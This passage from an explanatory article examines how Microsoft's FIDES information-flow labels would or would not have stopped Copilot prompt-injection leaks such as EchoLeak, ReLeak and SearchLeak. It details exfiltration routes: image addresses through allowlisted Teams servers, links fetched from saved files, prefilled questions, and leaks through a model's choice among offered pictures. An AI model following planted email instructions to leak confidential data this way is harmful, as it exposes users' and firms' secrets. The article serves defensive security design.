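That proposal would still have let EchoLeak through if Microsoft had applied it to Copilot's list of permitted image sites, because the image pointed to a Teams service, and Teams was on the list. The label would have been correct, but the software would have classed the destination as safe. To close this gap, Microsoft would have to either find every permitted site that forwards requests or treat every address the model writes as public, whichever site it names. The second option is stricter but doesn't depend on a list.

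### Keeping the email away from the model

FIDES might also have stopped the attack earlier. If Copilot's search had been a FIDES tool, the software would have stored the stranger's text in a variable and shown the model only the variable's name. The leave policy answers Marta's question, so the model would have had little reason to read the stranger's text.

But a variable's name doesn't show whether its contents matter, so the model may open it to check. The model also has to read outside text when Marta asks what a client wrote. The published planner fills in variables when it calls a tool but not when it writes its final answer, so the model must bring the client's email, or a quarantined model's summary of it, into its own context. Any planted instruction that survives the summary is then in the same context as the bid again.

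Costa and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that can never open a variable or query its contents. No real attack succeeded against it, even with the policies switched off, but it completed only 46.5 per cent of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 84.3 per cent for the unprotected planner. A Copilot built this way could forward an outside email to a colleague but couldn't tell Marta what was in it.

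### What Marta would lose

If the software treated every address the model writes as public, Marta would still get her answer about holidays, but without the image. She would also lose web pictures and clickable links in any answer that draws on internal data. If she asked where to upload the hospital bid, Copilot could show the upload page's address as plain text, and she would have to copy it into her browser.

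The software could restore some of these links by copying them unchanged from the email. A link that the hospital wrote contains nothing from the bid, so the hospital learns only that someone clicked it.

Copying pictures in the same way would be riskier, because the browser loads them automatically and the model's choice of picture can itself reveal information. If an attacker's email offered 1,000 picture addresses, the model's choice would reveal about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Two such choices would be enough to reveal a six-digit security code. The FIDES guarantee doesn't cover leaks through an agent's choices.

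Microsoft could get the same protection against image leaks without labels if Copilot never displayed a picture whose address the model had written. Labels would allow such pictures in answers based only on public material, such as an answer about a tourist site. An office assistant gives few such answers, so the simpler rule would work almost as well for images. Labels are more useful when an assistant has many ways to send data out, because the same labels apply to all of them.

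### Files, code and prefilled questions

Saving a file is a tool call, so FIDES would check it without any change to the design. The check depends on a declaration of what each tool may read and write. A developer would probably declare that Copilot's file tool writes to Marta's own storage, which only she can see, and the policy would allow the call. That declaration does not cover what happened in ReLeak, where Microsoft's servers later requested a link inside the saved file. FIDES would have blocked the save only if the developer had declared that saving a link may send a request to the site it points to.

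Under the FIDES rules, a saved file also inherits the label of everything that went into it. A document that Copilot wrote after reading the stranger's email would remain untrusted even in the firm's own storage, as long as the label was kept after the session ended.

The code interpreter has a similar weakness. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox had no outside connection. A developer who relied on that would have declared that running code sends nothing out, and the permitted-flow policy would have let the leak through.

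The trusted-action policy could have helped here, because it doesn't depend on what the sandbox can reach. If the software runs only programs that the model wrote in a trusted context, a stranger's email can't determine what the program does. Marta could still ask Copilot to add up the prices in a supplier's spreadsheet, because the model can write the program without reading the spreadsheet, and the software can pass the spreadsheet in as a variable. This approach fails if the model needs to look at the spreadsheet to find out which column holds the prices.

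SearchLeak would have been harder for FIDES to stop, because its instructions arrived as a question already filled in by a link. Costa and colleagues label the user's messages trusted by default, so FIDES would have trusted the attacker's words as if Marta had typed them. The researchers' policy for sending email accepts either a trusted request or permitted readers, and under such a policy FIDES would have allowed the leak as if she had intended it. They allow other labels for user messages where appropriate, so Copilot's page could have labelled text from a link as untrusted until Marta confirmed it.

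### What a planted email could still do

Even if every route for leaking data were closed, an email could still mislead the person who reads Copilot's answer. A stranger could make Copilot tell Marta that she can carry over ten days when the policy allows five, or give her a false bank account number for a supplier. FIDES would stop an agent from paying the false account on the email's instructions, but it can't stop Marta from paying it herself.

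Labels could still make such an answer easier to question. The finer integrity label lists everyone who may have influenced a text, and the software computes it without relying on the model. Copilot's interface could use this label to show that an outside email may have contributed to an answer. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to leave out its source, which the model followed, but the model could not have removed a notice that the software added. However, the notice would appear whenever Copilot had retrieved outside mail, even if the mail had no effect on the answer, so employees might soon ignore it.

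### Other designs for a retrieval assistant

Microsoft also worked with other AI companies and research institutes to find designs that resist prompt injection, which led to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They therefore restrict what an agent can do. Once it has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

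Some of their patterns suit Copilot better than others. In plan-then-execute, an agent decides on its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, so a planted email can't add a step such as forwarding the inbox. This would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot searched and then answered as planned, and the email changed what the answer contained.

The map-reduce pattern would have stopped the attack. It has separate model calls read the outside documents and return only restricted values, so the call that read the stranger's email would never have seen the bid. This suits questions such as "Which suppliers have sent a quote?" but not requests for a summary.

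Another of the patterns, which FIDES also uses, splits the work between two models. It protects an agent's actions better than a retrieval assistant's answers, because a summary of an email has to reach the user as free text. If Marta asks for a comparison of the email and the contract, the quarantined model has to read both, and planted text could make it put a contract price into an image address. The design is then safe only if the page shows that model's output as plain text, without rendering images or links.

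Map-reduce protects Marta whatever the page does with the answer, but it limits the questions she can ask. The two-model design and FIDES let her ask almost any question, provided Microsoft controls what the page does with the reply. These designs are more realistic for a general office assistant, since summarising mail is one of the main reasons to buy one.

### Where Microsoft has put label tracking

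In July 2025, Microsoft listed FIDES under "foundational research" and described such work as the basis of its next generation of defences. It has since moved label tracking into tools for developers. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses FIDES.

| Where | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES tutorial | Public research code | Demonstrates the planner |
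| Agent Framework | Experimental option for developers | Labels what tools return and checks tool calls |
| GitHub's server for AI agents | Option that developers switch on | Labels files and discussions by whether their repository is public or private |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Experimental, behind a switch | Keeps one label for the whole context and enforces policies on selected GitHub tools |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Product | Applies sensitivity labels to answers, with no public sign that it tracks untrusted sources |

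Microsoft released FIDES on 20 May 2026 in Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Developers have to turn FIDES on, and in mid-2026 it worked only in Python. The examples use models from Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI developers, but the label tracking is part of Agent Framework.

Agent Framework's version of FIDES has the same gap as the research paper. It checks tool calls before they run, but Microsoft's documentation leaves sanitizing model output to general good practice. Microsoft also advises developers to skip FIDES if their agent has no privileged tools, because "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". EchoLeak is a counterexample, since Copilot needed no privileged tool to leak data through an answer. The same guidance recommends FIDES for agents that read email, so a developer building a mail assistant without privileged tools would get conflicting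 advice.

The documentation, unlike the announcement, lists untrusted and public as the default labels for data from an unlabelled tool. It describes this default as secure. The default protects against instructions planted in the data but not against a leak of the data itself. If a developer forgot to label a tool that reads the salary list, the software would treat the salaries as public and let the agent send them out.

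GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses label tracking against an attack much like EchoLeak. In that attack, an outsider posts a request in a public code repository, and an agent with access to a private repository follows it and copies confidential material into a public comment. With label tracking, the agent can still read both repositories, but once its context contains both untrusted and private content, the software blocks it from posting publicly. The feature does not yet cover all tools.

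Microsoft has also published a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and adds labels. It supports some of the tools that give agents access to Microsoft 365 mail and Teams, so developers can experiment with label tracking on the kind of data that EchoLeak exposed. The gateway does not change how Copilot itself handles that data.

Copilot has part of what FIDES offers. According to Microsoft, it applies sensitivity labels to its answers and follows the customer's data-loss-prevention rules. If Marta's firm had marked the bid as confidential, an answer based on it could carry that mark, which resembles the confidentiality half of a FIDES label. Copilot has no equivalent for integrity, so the answer would carry the same mark whether or not a stranger's email had influenced it. The mark also couldn't stop a browser from loading an image unless the page checked the mark first.

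Microsoft (2026) describes a related control that checks users' prompts for sensitive data. It can stop Copilot from answering a prompt that contains such data or from using the data in a search. It also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Copilot. Marta's question about holidays contained no sensitive data, so this control would not have blocked it.

The ReLeak chains offer indirect evidence about Copilot. If Copilot was tracking labels in the summer of 2026, its checks did not cover any of the three routes Cato used.

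### Why adoption is slow

Microsoft has not explained why Copilot lacks label tracking, but its researchers and product teams describe several obstacles. One is that someone has to label the data. Email is easier to label because mail servers can often verify a message's claimed domain, and the software can mark outside senders as untrusted. Shared files are harder because some came from outside. GitHub's server marks everything from a private repository as trusted, which is simple but wrong for any text pasted in from outside.

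To add a new service to Microsoft's gateway, a developer also has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels through it and choose a policy. Microsoft would have to do something similar for every Copilot function that can affect the outside world, including background processes such as the one that followed links in saved files.

Another obstacle is that FIDES prevents agents from completing some tasks, although the AgentDojo results probably overstate this problem for a retrieval assistant. Those tests measured agents that act on outside text, and the policies often blocked the action. When Marta only asks a question, she can still read the answer and mainly loses its pictures and links. The problem grows as Copilot takes on more of an agent's work, such as answering clients with details from internal files, because the software must then refuse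 or ask her.

Microsoft argues that labels keep such requests rare, because the software needs to ask only when labels conflict. That may be true for a coding assistant that works mostly on private code, but a business mailbox brings outside mail and internal files together all day, so conflicts could be routine there. Agent Framework's approval requests also show little more than the tool's name and the label that caused the block.

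Before committing to the policies, a firm that builds its own agent can measure how often they would interrupt ordinary work. Agent Framework has a mode that tracks labels and records violations without blocking anything.
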